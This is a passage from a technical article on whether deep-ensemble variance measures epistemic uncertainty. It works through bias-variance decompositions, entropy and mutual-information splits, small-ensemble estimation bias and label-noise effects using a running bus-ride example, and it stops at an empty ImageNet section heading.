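# Ensemble variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning

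## Prediction error, label noise and deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that share one architecture and one training set but start from different random weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, which differ more on some inputs than on others. Researchers and engineers commonly read the size of that difference, the ensemble spread, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true relation between input and label and which more knowledge could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the label itself, and more training data cannot remove it. An engineer who can tell the two apart knows where collecting more data would help and where it would not. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes deep ensembles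 as the de facto gold standard for quantifying uncertainty.

Whether ensemble variance measures epistemic uncertainty depends on how it relates to prediction error, which statisticians have long divided into parts. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the idea of a trade-off between two of these parts, bias and variance, at least as far back as Grenander's work in 1952. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, brought the decomposition to neural network researchers.

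### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a network predicts how many minutes a bus ride takes, given the hour of departure. (Predicting a number, as opposed to a category, is regression.) Call the hour x and the observed duration y, the label. The usual assumption is that

y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the true mean duration at that hour and ε is noise, which has mean zero and variance σ². Nothing about the hour indicates which value ε will take on a given day.

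The prediction is random too, though less obviously so. Someone who had recorded a different month of rides would have ended up with a different network. So would someone who kept the same rides and changed the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Write ŷ for the prediction of one trained network at x, and m for the average of ŷ over every training set of that size that might have turned up and every seed. The error of one network on one new label is then the sum of three gaps:

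y − ŷ = ε + (f(x) − m) + (m − ŷ)

Now square both sides and average over new labels, training sets and seeds. The squares of the three gaps survive, and the products between them drop out. Noise in a new label has mean zero and no connection with the training run, so its product with either of the other gaps averages to zero. The middle gap is a constant, and the last gap averages to zero because m is the average of ŷ, so their product goes as well. What remains is

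expected squared error = σ² + (f(x) − m)² + E[(ŷ − m)²]

where E stands for the average over training sets and seeds. The first term is the noise, an average over new labels only. The second is the squared bias, bias being the gap between the true mean and the prediction averaged over all retrainings. The third is the variance, which measures how far a single trained network's prediction scatters around that average.

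Suppose the ride at eight in the morning takes 8 minutes on half of all days and 12 minutes on the other half, so the true mean is 10 and the noise variance is 4. If the retrained networks predict 11 on average, with a variance of 2, the expected squared error is 4 (noise) + 1 (squared bias) + 2 (variance of the predictions) = 7. To check this, suppose half of the training runs predict 9.59 and the other half 12.41, which gives the required mean and variance. Against labels of 8 and 12, the four equally likely squared errors are about 2.5, 19.5, 5.8 and 0.2, and their mean is 7. A perfect predictor would always answer 10 and still have an expected squared error of 4, so better predictions could reduce the error by at most 3.

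The split between bias and variance depends on what one averages over. Geman and colleagues averaged over training sets alone. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) compares several conventions, including one that computes a separate bias for each seed and averages them. That convention moves some of the scatter between seeds into the bias term. If the bus prediction, averaged over training sets, varied between seeds with a variance of 0.5, the "bias" would be 1.5 and the "variance" 1.5, with the total still 7. In a simplified network that Adlam and Pennington could analyse exactly, the bias under this convention becomes infinite at the size where the network can only just fit its training data, unlike bias in the usual sense. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues,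 2018) averages over training sets and seeds together, as the formula above does. This is the sensible choice for ensembles, since the seed is what makes their members differ.

The additive decomposition is also specific to squared error. It applies to classification if one scores the predicted probabilities by their squared distance from the correct answer, but Neal notes that cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers) and the number of mistakes have no such simple decomposition.

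On real data, the true mean f(x) is unknown. When Neal and colleagues measured bias on image datasets, they trained 50 networks of each size on resampled training sets and used the observed labels in place of the true means, which assumes that the labels contain no noise. In the bus ride example, this method would give a squared bias of about 5, because it would count the noise variance of 4 as bias. Separating noise from bias requires several labels for the same input, but most datasets have only one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) mentions repeated measurements and crowds of human annotators as ways to get more.

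### Two kinds of uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the two terms by comparing the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because even the best possible model can offer only probabilities, while the uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary gives the answer. They also borrow an example in which a weather forecaster is sure that the chance of rain is 50% in one case, but in another estimates it at 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is uncertain.

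Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the distinction may not matter if someone must act at once on the best available probability. It starts to matter when they have another option, such as declining to answer or choosing which examples to label next.

The two terms seem to map simply onto the error formula, with noise as aleatoric uncertainty and variance as epistemic. The 4 in the bus example stays however many rides one records, while the 2 exists because a finite training set and a random training run do not fully determine the prediction. A deep ensemble then looks like a direct way to measure the epistemic part, since training several networks and measuring their scatter more or less follows the definition of variance.

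An argument from retraining supports this. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same, up to numerical error, when one retrains a model on the same data from new initial weights. It seems right, then, that whatever changes between such runs must be something other than the randomness of a new label. But a quantity that stays the same across runs need not be noise, because bias stays the same too.

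Bias has no obvious place in the mapping. By the definitions it should be epistemic, since someone who knew the true mean was 10 would stop predicting 11. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue for this in *Position*, counting bias among several sources of epistemic uncertainty. On their view, the epistemic part of the bus error is 3. But the variance of the predictions doesn't measure how far their average is from the truth. Geman and colleagues describe an extreme case, a predictor that ignores its training data and always returns the same preselected function. Its variance is zero, and an ensemble of a thousand copies would all give the same prediction. If that prediction is 15 minutes for the eight o'clock bus, the squared bias is 25.

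### Irreducible, given these inputs

Calling noise "irreducible" assumes a fixed set of input features. Suppose the eight o'clock bus takes 12 minutes when it rains and 8 when it is dry, and it rains on half the days. For a network that receives only the hour, the weather adds noise with variance 4, and more rides recorded with only the hour will never remove it. If a rain sensor's reading is added to the input, the noise disappears and the network can learn the two true means, 12 and 8.

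The old network still sees only the hour and makes the same errors as before, but those errors now decompose differently. Its average prediction of 11 is 1 minute from the truth on rainy days and 3 minutes away on dry days. The squared bias is therefore 1 on half the days and 9 on the other half, which averages to 5. With no noise and an unchanged variance of 2, the total is 0 + 5 + 2 = 7. Four units of error have moved from noise to bias because someone changed what was measured. An ensemble of such networks would show the same spread before and after that change.

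Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of data points that overlap when plotted along one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. They add that more features make the model harder to fit and require more data, so aleatoric uncertainty goes down while epistemic uncertainty goes up. In the bus example, each recorded ride now bears directly on only one kind of weather. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are relative to a setting (the inputs, the possible labels, the class of models and the distribution of the data), and they cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argued in 2009 that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Gillis and Trappenberg likewise treat the division as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

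The distinction is still useful because, once the features are fixed, the 4 and the 2 are different quantities that need different remedies. But a large aleatoric estimate does not prove that the error cannot be reduced.

### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method now called deep ensembles. Averaging several networks to improve accuracy was already common, but they wanted to estimate uncertainty.

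Each network in their recipe predicts a distribution over labels. For the bus ride it would have two outputs, a mean μ and a variance s², and training would minimize

log(s²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2s²)

averaged over the training examples. The second term punishes a network that predicts a small variance and then misses by a lot. The first punishes it for predicting a large variance everywhere. A classifier needs no such change, because it already outputs a probability for each class. The recipe has an optional extra, adversarial training, which adds slightly altered copies of the training inputs, each nudged in a direction that raises the loss, in order to smooth the predictions.

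One then trains M of these networks independently, with M = 5 as the recommended default. All members have the same architecture, loss and complete training set, but each has a different random seed, which determines its initial weights and the order of its training examples.

The authors also considered varying the data. Bagging, an older technique, trains each member on a bootstrap sample of N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N available. A given example appears in such a sample with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 63% for large N, so each member misses more than a third of the data. In their experiments, bagging made the results worse, and random initialization plus shuffling gave enough variety for good performance. Leaving bagging out was a reasonable engineering decision, but it means that every member trains on the same data. The ensemble therefore doesn't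 measure how the network's predictions would change with a different training set, although training sets are one of the two things that the variance in the error formula averages over.

The ensemble weights its members equally. In classification, it averages their predicted probabilities for each class. In regression, it combines their predicted Gaussian distributions into a mixture. The mixture's mean is the average of the members' means, and its variance reflects both the members' predicted variances and the spread of their means.

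Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed in a small experiment that both contributions matter. They drew 20 training points from the curve y = x³ and added noise with a standard deviation of 3. A common shortcut at the time was to train networks that each output a single number and to treat the variance of those numbers as the whole uncertainty. They found that this worked less well than using networks that learn a variance. One reason is that the labels scatter around the curve with a variance of 9, however closely the networks agree on where the curve runs.

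They wrote that it was "not obvious when and why" an ensemble of networks should give good uncertainty estimates, and they did not claim to have a theory.

### Posteriors, and why the data allow many networks

The approach they were competing with was Bayesian. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a distribution that assigns each candidate model a probability before any data come in. After seeing the data, one multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that this model gives to the data, and rescales so that the total is one. The result is the posterior, the distribution over models after the data have been taken into account. In symbols, for a model h and data D,

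p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h)

To predict a label, one averages the predictions of all the models, weighting each by its posterior probability. Epistemic uncertainty is high when the posterior covers many different models, and the posterior normally narrows as data accumulate.

The average prediction alone is not enough to tell how wide the posterior is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare someone who knows that a coin is fair with someone who thinks every possible bias is equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half. They differ only in how far their candidate models scatter around that figure, which is why people look at the spread of an ensemble as well as its mean.

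For a neural network, the candidate models are all possible settings of its weights, and the exact posterior cannot be computed in practice. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give this as the reason practitioners so often use deep ensembles. The ensemble members are treated as a few draws from the posterior, but the basic method does not guarantee that they are. It specifies no prior and weights every member equally.

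Ensemble members can differ because modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training label exactly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained without explicit safeguards against overfitting, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, again without such safeguards, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly and got 85.75% of the test images right. Philosophers and theorists are still working on why a perfect fit does so little harm on natural data, as in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

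A perfect fit to the training labels therefore does little to determine which function a network has learned. The same is true of a linear model with more weights than training examples because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the equations for a perfect fit have infinitely many solutions. For example, if a model has two weights and a single training example with input (1, 1) and label 10, any two weights that add up to 10 fit it. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, can only add the same amount to both weights here. It therefore goes from (0, 0) to (5, 5), from (3, 1) to (6, 4), and from (0, 4) to (3, 7). All three models predict 20 for the new input (2, 2). For (1, 0) they predict 5, 6 and 3, and they disagree only because they started from different weights.

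Seeds have a comparable effect in deep networks, although these are nonlinear and their training is harder to follow. Gillis and Trappenberg summarize work which found that networks trained from different seeds end up in separate regions of low training loss in weight space, with barriers of high loss between them.

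## How an ensemble's uncertainty is split in two

A deep ensemble with M members gives M predictions for each input. Practitioners reduce these to two numbers, one for aleatoric and one for epistemic uncertainty. The formulas depend on whether the ensemble predicts a quantity or a category.

### Predicting a quantity

In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, member i of a regression ensemble outputs a mean μᵢ and a noise variance sᵢ², and the ensemble combines these distributions into a mixture. To draw a label from the mixture, one picks a member at random and then draws from that member's distribution. A label y from member i misses the ensemble's mean μ̄ by

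y − μ̄ = (y − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ̄)

Squaring and averaging removes the product of the two gaps, because the first gap averages to zero for every member. What remains is the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the sᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

Practitioners read the average noise variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks predict means of 9.59 and 12.41 minutes for the eight o'clock bus, and both predict a noise variance of 4. These means average 11 and have a variance of 2, so the total variance is 6.

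*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) credits this split to Kendall and Gal (2017) and Depeweg and colleagues (2018). *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two parts for a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose posterior has an exact formula. There the epistemic part is the variance of the posterior rather than the variance across a few trained networks.

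### Predicting a category

A classifier gives a probability pₖ to each class k, and the usual measure of its uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it is largest when all classes are equally probable. Writing p̄ for the average of the members' probabilities, the split is

H(p̄) = average of the H(pᵢ) + mutual information

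The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the members' predictions serves as the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two, called the mutual information, serves as the epistemic part. The mutual information is never negative, because averaging distributions that differ gives one with higher entropy than they have on average. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, explain that the name refers to the information that the identity of a randomly picked member carries about the predicted class. If all members give the same probabilities, that information is zero.

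Gillis and Trappenberg trace the identity to Ash in 1965 and say it is standard for choosing which examples to label, declining to answer and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose that, in a choice between classes A and B, three ensemble members give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' own entropies are 0.325, 0.325 and 0.611, which average 0.420, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.191. If all three members give A a probability of 0.7 instead, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 0.611, and the mutual information is 0. Both ensembles output 70% for A, but someone who trusts the split would collect more data in the first case and treat the uncertainty in the second as inherent randomness, like that of a biased coin.

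Variance can play the same role as mutual information. Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction by

U(p) = 1 − Σ pₖ²

which is the chance that two labels drawn independently from p differ. The split then reads

U(p̄) = average of the U(pᵢ) + variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes

For the members at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, this gives 0.42 = 0.26 + 0.16, and for the three members at 0.7 it gives 0.42 = 0.42 + 0. The formula is the law of total variance again. If a class is coded as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not, a member that gives the class probability p predicts a variance of p(1 − p). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) writes the split this way for each class, and summing over the classes gives U.

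The two versions are closely related. Toure and Stephens approximate the entropy by a quadratic curve around the average prediction and find that

mutual information ≈ ½ Σ (variance of pₖ) / (mean of pₖ)

For the members at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, this gives 0.1905, which happens to match the exact value to four decimal places. Dividing by the mean gives more weight to disagreement about an improbable class. Two members that give a disease probabilities of 0 and 0.02 have the same variance as two that give it 0.49 and 0.51, but the mutual information is about 0.007 for the first pair and 0.0002 for the second.

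Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, including that it stay the same when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Mutual information lacks this property. Toure and Stephens accept that in exchange for sensitivity to disagreement about rare classes, where variance is necessarily tiny. They tested a score built from the terms of their formula on a Bayesian network that grades photographs of diabetic eye disease. Using only the terms for the grades that need treatment, they reduced a measure of missed serious cases by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Some of the gain over mutual information presumably comes from ignoring the harmless grades.

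Wimmer and colleagues also object, more convincingly, that mutual information is not at its largest under complete ignorance. Treating every probability of A from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives a mutual information of 0.193 nats, barely more than that of the three members above. Two members that assign probability 1 to opposite classes give 0.693 nats.

### Beside the error formula

These splits look much like the decomposition of squared error into noise, bias and variance. The table compares that decomposition with the regression version of the split, with the bus figures in brackets.

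| | Expected squared error of one network | Total variance of an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | scatter of real labels around the true mean (4) | average noise variance that the members predict (4) |
| Bias | squared gap between the true mean and the average prediction (1) | no counterpart |
| Variance | scatter of predictions over training sets and seeds (2) | scatter of the members' means over a few seeds, with one training set (2) |
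| Sum | 7 | 6 |

The values in the ensemble's column are computed from the members' predictions alone, which depend on real bus rides only through training. Adding ten minutes to every member's prediction would leave the total variance at 6 but raise the expected squared error of one network from 7 to 4 + 121 + 2 = 127.

Even the noise row compares two different things, because a member's predicted variance can include bias as well as noise. The training loss is lowest when that variance equals the member's average squared error. A network that always predicts 11 for a ride with a true mean of 10 would therefore learn a noise variance of 5 if its variance fitted the labels at that hour as well as possible. One unit of that variance comes from bias, but the ensemble's aleatoric term would include it.

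The ensemble's total equals the expected squared error of its averaged prediction if the true function behaves like one more draw from the pool that produced the members. This holds for a Bayesian with the right prior and an exact posterior. Otherwise, the variance term may measure an error that averaging has already removed. For example, averaging over all retrained bus networks removes the variance of 2 but leaves the bias. The prediction is then 11 minutes every time, and its expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5.

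The same thing can be written as an exact identity for classifiers. The Brier score of a prediction is its squared distance from the correct answer, where the correct answer has a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Call that answer y. For each member,

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Square this, sum over the classes and average over the members. As before, the product of the two gaps drops out, leaving

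variance of the members' probabilities = average member's Brier score − ensemble's Brier score

The members give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. If A is correct, their scores are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.34, and the ensemble's score is 0.18. If B is correct, the members' average is 1.14 and the ensemble's score is 0.98. The difference is 0.16 in both cases, which is the variance computed earlier. Abe and colleagues print this equation with the sign reversed in their main text but derive it correctly in an appendix, where they add that it holds for each data point separately.

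So the variance of an ensemble is exactly the amount by which its error is lower than the average error of its members. This reduction can be large even when the ensemble is badly wrong, as in this example when B is correct.

### Losses other than squared error

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the class that occurred. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the true probabilities. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that expected loss is still the sum of noise, bias and variance for a family of losses that includes both. The result is older, and Pfau posted a version of the proof in 2013.

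A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function F, a curve that bends upwards everywhere:

D(a‖b) = F(a) − F(b) − F′(b)(a − b)

This is the height of the curve at a above the tangent line that touches it at b. If F(a) = a², then D is the squared distance (a − b)². If F is the negative of the entropy (with several classes, the slope F′ becomes a list of slopes), D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ aₖ log(aₖ/bₖ), which equals the cross-entropy when a puts all its probability on one class. For a label Y with mean Ȳ and a prediction P that varies between training runs,

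E D(Y‖P) = E D(Y‖Ȳ) + D(Ȳ‖c) + E D(c‖P)

The terms on the right are the noise, the bias and the variance. Here c is the central prediction, the point with the smallest average divergence D(c‖P) to the predictions. In *Ensembling over Classifiers*, Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) show that c can be found by applying F′ to every prediction, averaging the results, and applying the inverse of F′. For squared error, F′ doubles each prediction, so c is the usual mean. For cross-entropy, F′ takes logarithms, so c is found by averaging the log-probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling so that the class probabilities sum to one.

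For the three members at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, that gives A a probability of 0.765, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary average. If these three were all the networks that training could produce, the variance term would be 0.204 and the mutual information 0.191. The two values differ because mutual information averages the divergence from each member to the ordinary mean, D(pᵢ‖p̄), while the variance term averages the divergence from the central prediction to each member, D(c‖pᵢ).

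Averaging the members' log-probabilities gives a prediction of 0.765, whose cross-entropy is 0.204 lower than the members' average whichever class is correct. The ordinary average of probabilities, which deep ensembles use, lowers cross-entropy by 0.115 if A is correct and by 0.450 if B is. Gupta and colleagues prove that averaging log-probabilities reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, whereas ordinary averaging can raise or lower the bias, and did lower it in their experiments.

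Neal's remark that cross-entropy has no simple decomposition is therefore true only if the centre must be the ordinary average. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, requires that the three terms add up and that the variance not depend on the labels. He proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences meet these requirements, up to an invertible change of variables. The absolute error and the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, have no such decomposition around any centre.

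### Five members are a small sample

The ensemble identities above hold exactly for any set of trained members. But the goal is usually to estimate how much networks would vary over all possible seeds, and five members are a small sample for that.

Dividing the sum of squared deviations by M, as the identities require, gives a variance that is too low by 20% on average when M = 5, because the members lie closer to their own mean than to the mean over all seeds. Dividing by M − 1 corrects this. The scatter of the estimate remains, however. If the members' outputs at an input follow a Gaussian distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance, relative to the true one, is

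√(2/(M − 1))

which is about 0.71 for five members. If the true variance over seeds is 2, then 95% of five-member ensembles will give an estimate between 0.24 and 5.6. Getting the relative standard error down to 0.1 would take 201 members.

This matters most when someone ranks inputs by their spread. Suppose two inputs have the same true variance and the members' deviations at one are independent of those at the other. One variance estimate will be more than twice the other in slightly more than half of five-member ensembles.

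Averages over many inputs are much steadier than estimates for single inputs. Wimmer and colleagues varied the ensemble size from 2 to 50 on tabular data and found fairly stable entropy-based estimates. For image tasks, they trained ten members and averaged the results of every possible group of five. The estimates again changed little, apart from some very noisy settings such as training on 1% of the data. Averaging over the groups hides how far off one group of five can be, so the result is reassuring about the typical level of the estimates but gives little evidence about a single ensemble's estimate for a single input.

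Mutual information also comes out too low in small ensembles. Christensen and colleagues show that the expected shortfall equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ensemble's mean prediction to the mean over infinitely many members. For example, if two thirds of all seeds lead to a network that predicts 0.9 and the rest to one that predicts 0.3, the mutual information over all seeds is 0.191, but it would average 0.151 in ensembles of five and only 0.091 in ensembles of two.

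No fixed factor like M/(M − 1) corrects this bias in general. Christensen and colleagues use the jackknife, which recomputes the mutual information with each member left out in turn and extrapolates from the drop. For three members that predict 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it would raise the estimate from 0.191 to 0.298. The correction is approximate, and they warn that it may leave some bias with few members, particularly if the predictions are close to 0 or 1.

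### Splits that a small ensemble cannot produce

A small ensemble is noisy, and it also cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If five members each assign probability 1 to one of two classes, the average entropy is zero. The members can then split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives a mutual information of 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. Values in between require at least one member to assign some probability to both classes, which raises the average entropy and so counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

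Say four members give A a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The average is 0.98, with a total entropy of 0.098, of which the formula assigns 0.065 to aleatoric uncertainty and 0.033 to epistemic. With fifty members, the same average could come from 49 networks that are certain of A and one that is certain of B. All 0.098 would then be epistemic, which is impossible with five members at that average.

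Christensen and colleagues map which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty an ensemble cannot produce. They conjecture that the boundary consists of ensembles in which all members but one are certain and the last divides its probability between two classes. The aleatoric part of such an ensemble is at most log(2)/M, about 0.139 nats for five members. They prove the conjecture for two classes. If two members are both uncertain, one can shift their probabilities by equal amounts in opposite directions, which lowers the average entropy without changing the average prediction or the total entropy, so the original ensemble cannot be on the boundary. For more than two classes, their simulations support the conjecture, but they have no proof.

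Near zero, the boundary forces the aleatoric part to be larger than the epistemic part. This affects confident networks most, since their predictions cluster there. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the epistemic share of the total fell with larger networks and rose with more ensemble members. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the boundary is one of several causes of the fall, and advise against treating the two parts as independent when the aleatoric part is small. In practice, the two are often strongly correlated.

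Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, also regard the additive split as unreliable for finite ensembles. They discuss an alternative proposed by Schweighofer and colleagues in 2023, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of members instead of using the averaged prediction. The computation grows with the square of the ensemble size, which is trivial for five members but less so for a hundred. Gillis and colleagues propose a score that needs less computation. It compares the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable classes with the spread of the members' predictions for those two. For five-member deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, the ranking of test images by this score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by mutual information. The correlation was 0.77 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, because members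 can agree on the most probable classes and still disagree about the rest.

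## Label noise as irreducible error and as a source of variance

The noise term in the error formula covers only the randomness of a new label. The training labels are random in the same way, and a network fitted to them partly fits their noise. Label noise therefore raises the expected error both by making the new label unpredictable and by shifting the network's prediction of it.

### Noise in the training labels

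Suppose buses leave at ten hours of the day, and we predict a ride's duration at each hour by averaging the rides recorded at that hour. This is a linear regression with d = 10 parameters, one for each hour. With n = 100 rides, ten per hour, each prediction is an average of ten labels. If the noise variance is 4, each prediction has a variance of 4/10 = 0.4 around the true mean. With 1,000 rides, that variance falls to 0.04. In both cases, the duration of a new ride has a variance of 4 around the true mean.

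The result holds for least-squares regression in general, provided that the inputs are fixed, the true relation is linear and no feature is redundant. Put the training inputs in a matrix X with n rows and d columns, and write the labels as y = Xw + ε, where w is the list of true weights. The fitted values are Hy, with

H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Multiplying by H leaves Xw unchanged, so the error in the fitted values is Hε. At training input i this error has variance σ²Hᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of H always sum to d, so the average over the training inputs is

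σ²d/n

Label noise is the only source of variance here, since with noiseless labels every training set would give the true weights. The 0.4 is therefore aleatoric if uncertainty is classified by its cause, but epistemic if it is classified by whether more data can reduce it, because training on more rides shrinks the 0.4. For this reason, Jiménez and colleagues count the effects of a finite training set as epistemic uncertainty.

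Least squares has a single solution in this setting, so ensemble members trained to convergence from different seeds would all reach the same weights. Their spread would be 0, although the variance is 0.4.

### When every label is fitted exactly

The many solutions that let an overparameterized network fit its training labels exactly all agree at the training inputs. Suppose departure times are recorded to the second, so that no two rides share an input, and one ride took 12 minutes although the true mean for its departure time is 10. Ensemble members that fit the labels exactly all predict 12 at that time. Their spread is 0, but each is wrong by 2 minutes, which is the noise in that label.

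The squared gap between the prediction and the true mean, averaged over the possible training labels, is 4. The expected squared error on a new ride with the same departure time is then 4 + 4 = 8, twice that of a perfect predictor. The formula σ²d/n also gives 4 when d = n, the point at which a linear model has just enough parameters to fit every label.

The members can differ away from the training inputs, but label noise still shifts their predictions in the same way. In the earlier model with two weights, three starting points led to predictions of 5, 6 and 3 for the input (1, 0). If noise had changed the model's one training label from 10 to 12, gradient descent would have added 1 more to each weight, and the predictions would have been 6, 7 and 4, with different errors but the same spread.

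Very wide networks behave in a similar way. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, give a formula for the prediction of such a network averaged over all seeds. The labels enter it linearly, with coefficients aᵢ(x) that depend only on the inputs and the training settings. Noise εᵢ in the training labels therefore adds

Σ aᵢ(x) εᵢ

to the average prediction at x. Training more members on the same labels does nothing to remove this term.

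### Learning the noise variance

The other part of a regression ensemble's total variance is the noise variance s² that each member predicts through its second output. Training minimizes log(s²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2s²), whose slope with respect to s² is

(s² − (y − μ)²)/(2s⁴)

It is zero when s² equals the squared residual, (y − μ)².

When the mean output fits a label exactly, the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted variance s² is 1/(2s²), which is positive however small s² becomes. As Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, training keeps pushing the predicted variance towards zero, and pushes harder the smaller it gets. The loss can fall without limit. It is 1.19 with a residual of 2 and s² = 4, and −1.80 with a residual of 0.1 and s² = 0.01. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance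 Regression*, prove that their idealized version of the problem has no finite minimum. In a network, one exactly fitted label is enough to send the loss towards minus infinity.

At a fitted training input, both terms of the ensemble's total variance can thus be close to 0 while the expected squared error on a new ride is 8. Classifiers have a related problem, even without a second output. The cross-entropy of a training label falls as the network's probability for that label approaches 1, even if the label is wrong, so training pushes a network that can fit every label toward low entropy on every training input.

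The obvious countermeasure is regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, but it can cause the opposite failure. If the penalty falls mainly on the mean output, the network may predict nearly the same duration at all hours and treat the difference between rush hour and midnight as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues show that the loss still has no lower limit when only one of the two outputs is penalized. When they penalized both, they found a comparatively narrow range of settings in which neither output collapsed, sometimes with a sharp transition at its edge.

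Training the mean and variance together can also cause a problem. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is proportional in size to (y − μ)/s², so a large predicted variance weakens a label's effect on the mean. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) describes how training can increasingly ignore badly fitted regions as a result. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see this problem in their experiments, but the collapse of the variance was severe.

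### Keeping the estimate away from zero

The most direct remedy is to estimate the noise from labels that were not used to fit the mean. Jordahn and colleagues train a network to predict the mean, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out data. Their variance output is a linear function of the network's intermediate layers, because the last layer may have discarded information that is useful for predicting the noise but not the mean. For predicting the energy of small molecules at absolute zero, this method had an average negative log-likelihood of −3.46 (lower is better), against −2.98 for the best network that learned both outputs together.

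They also found that many older training methods do well if one rescales their variances on held-out data afterwards, which suggests that the fresh labels matter more than the training method. However, held-out residuals include the network's own error, so the estimate comes out too high instead of too low (7 instead of 4 in the original bus example).

Early stopping instead uses held-out labels to decide when to end training. These labels make the collapse easy to detect. If s² has fallen to 0.01 and a held-out label differs from the predicted mean by 2, the loss on that label is about 198. However, the best time to stop for the variance may be too early for the mean. Jordahn and colleagues cite evidence that very large networks can keep improving after they have fitted every training label, so they doubt that holding back the mean is the right solution.

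A network cannot fit both 8 and 12 minutes for the same input, so repeated labels that differ always leave a residual. If the network fits the average of k labels at each input, the mean squared residual is σ²(k − 1)/k, which underestimates the noise variance σ². When σ² is 4, the mean squared residual is 2 with two labels and 3.6 with ten. Multiplying it by k/(k − 1) corrects the underestimate. Repeated labels also reduce the effect of noise on the fitted mean, since the average of ten labels has a noise variance of only 0.4.

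Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured that second benefit on image datasets with several human labels per image, treating the distribution of human answers as the truth. When they trained networks on one label per image, a median of 59% of the expected loss was reducible, compared with 37% when they trained on the full distribution of answers. The irreducible loss is a property of the images and so is the same in both cases, which means the reducible loss must have fallen by about 60%.

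### Correlated estimates on ImageNet

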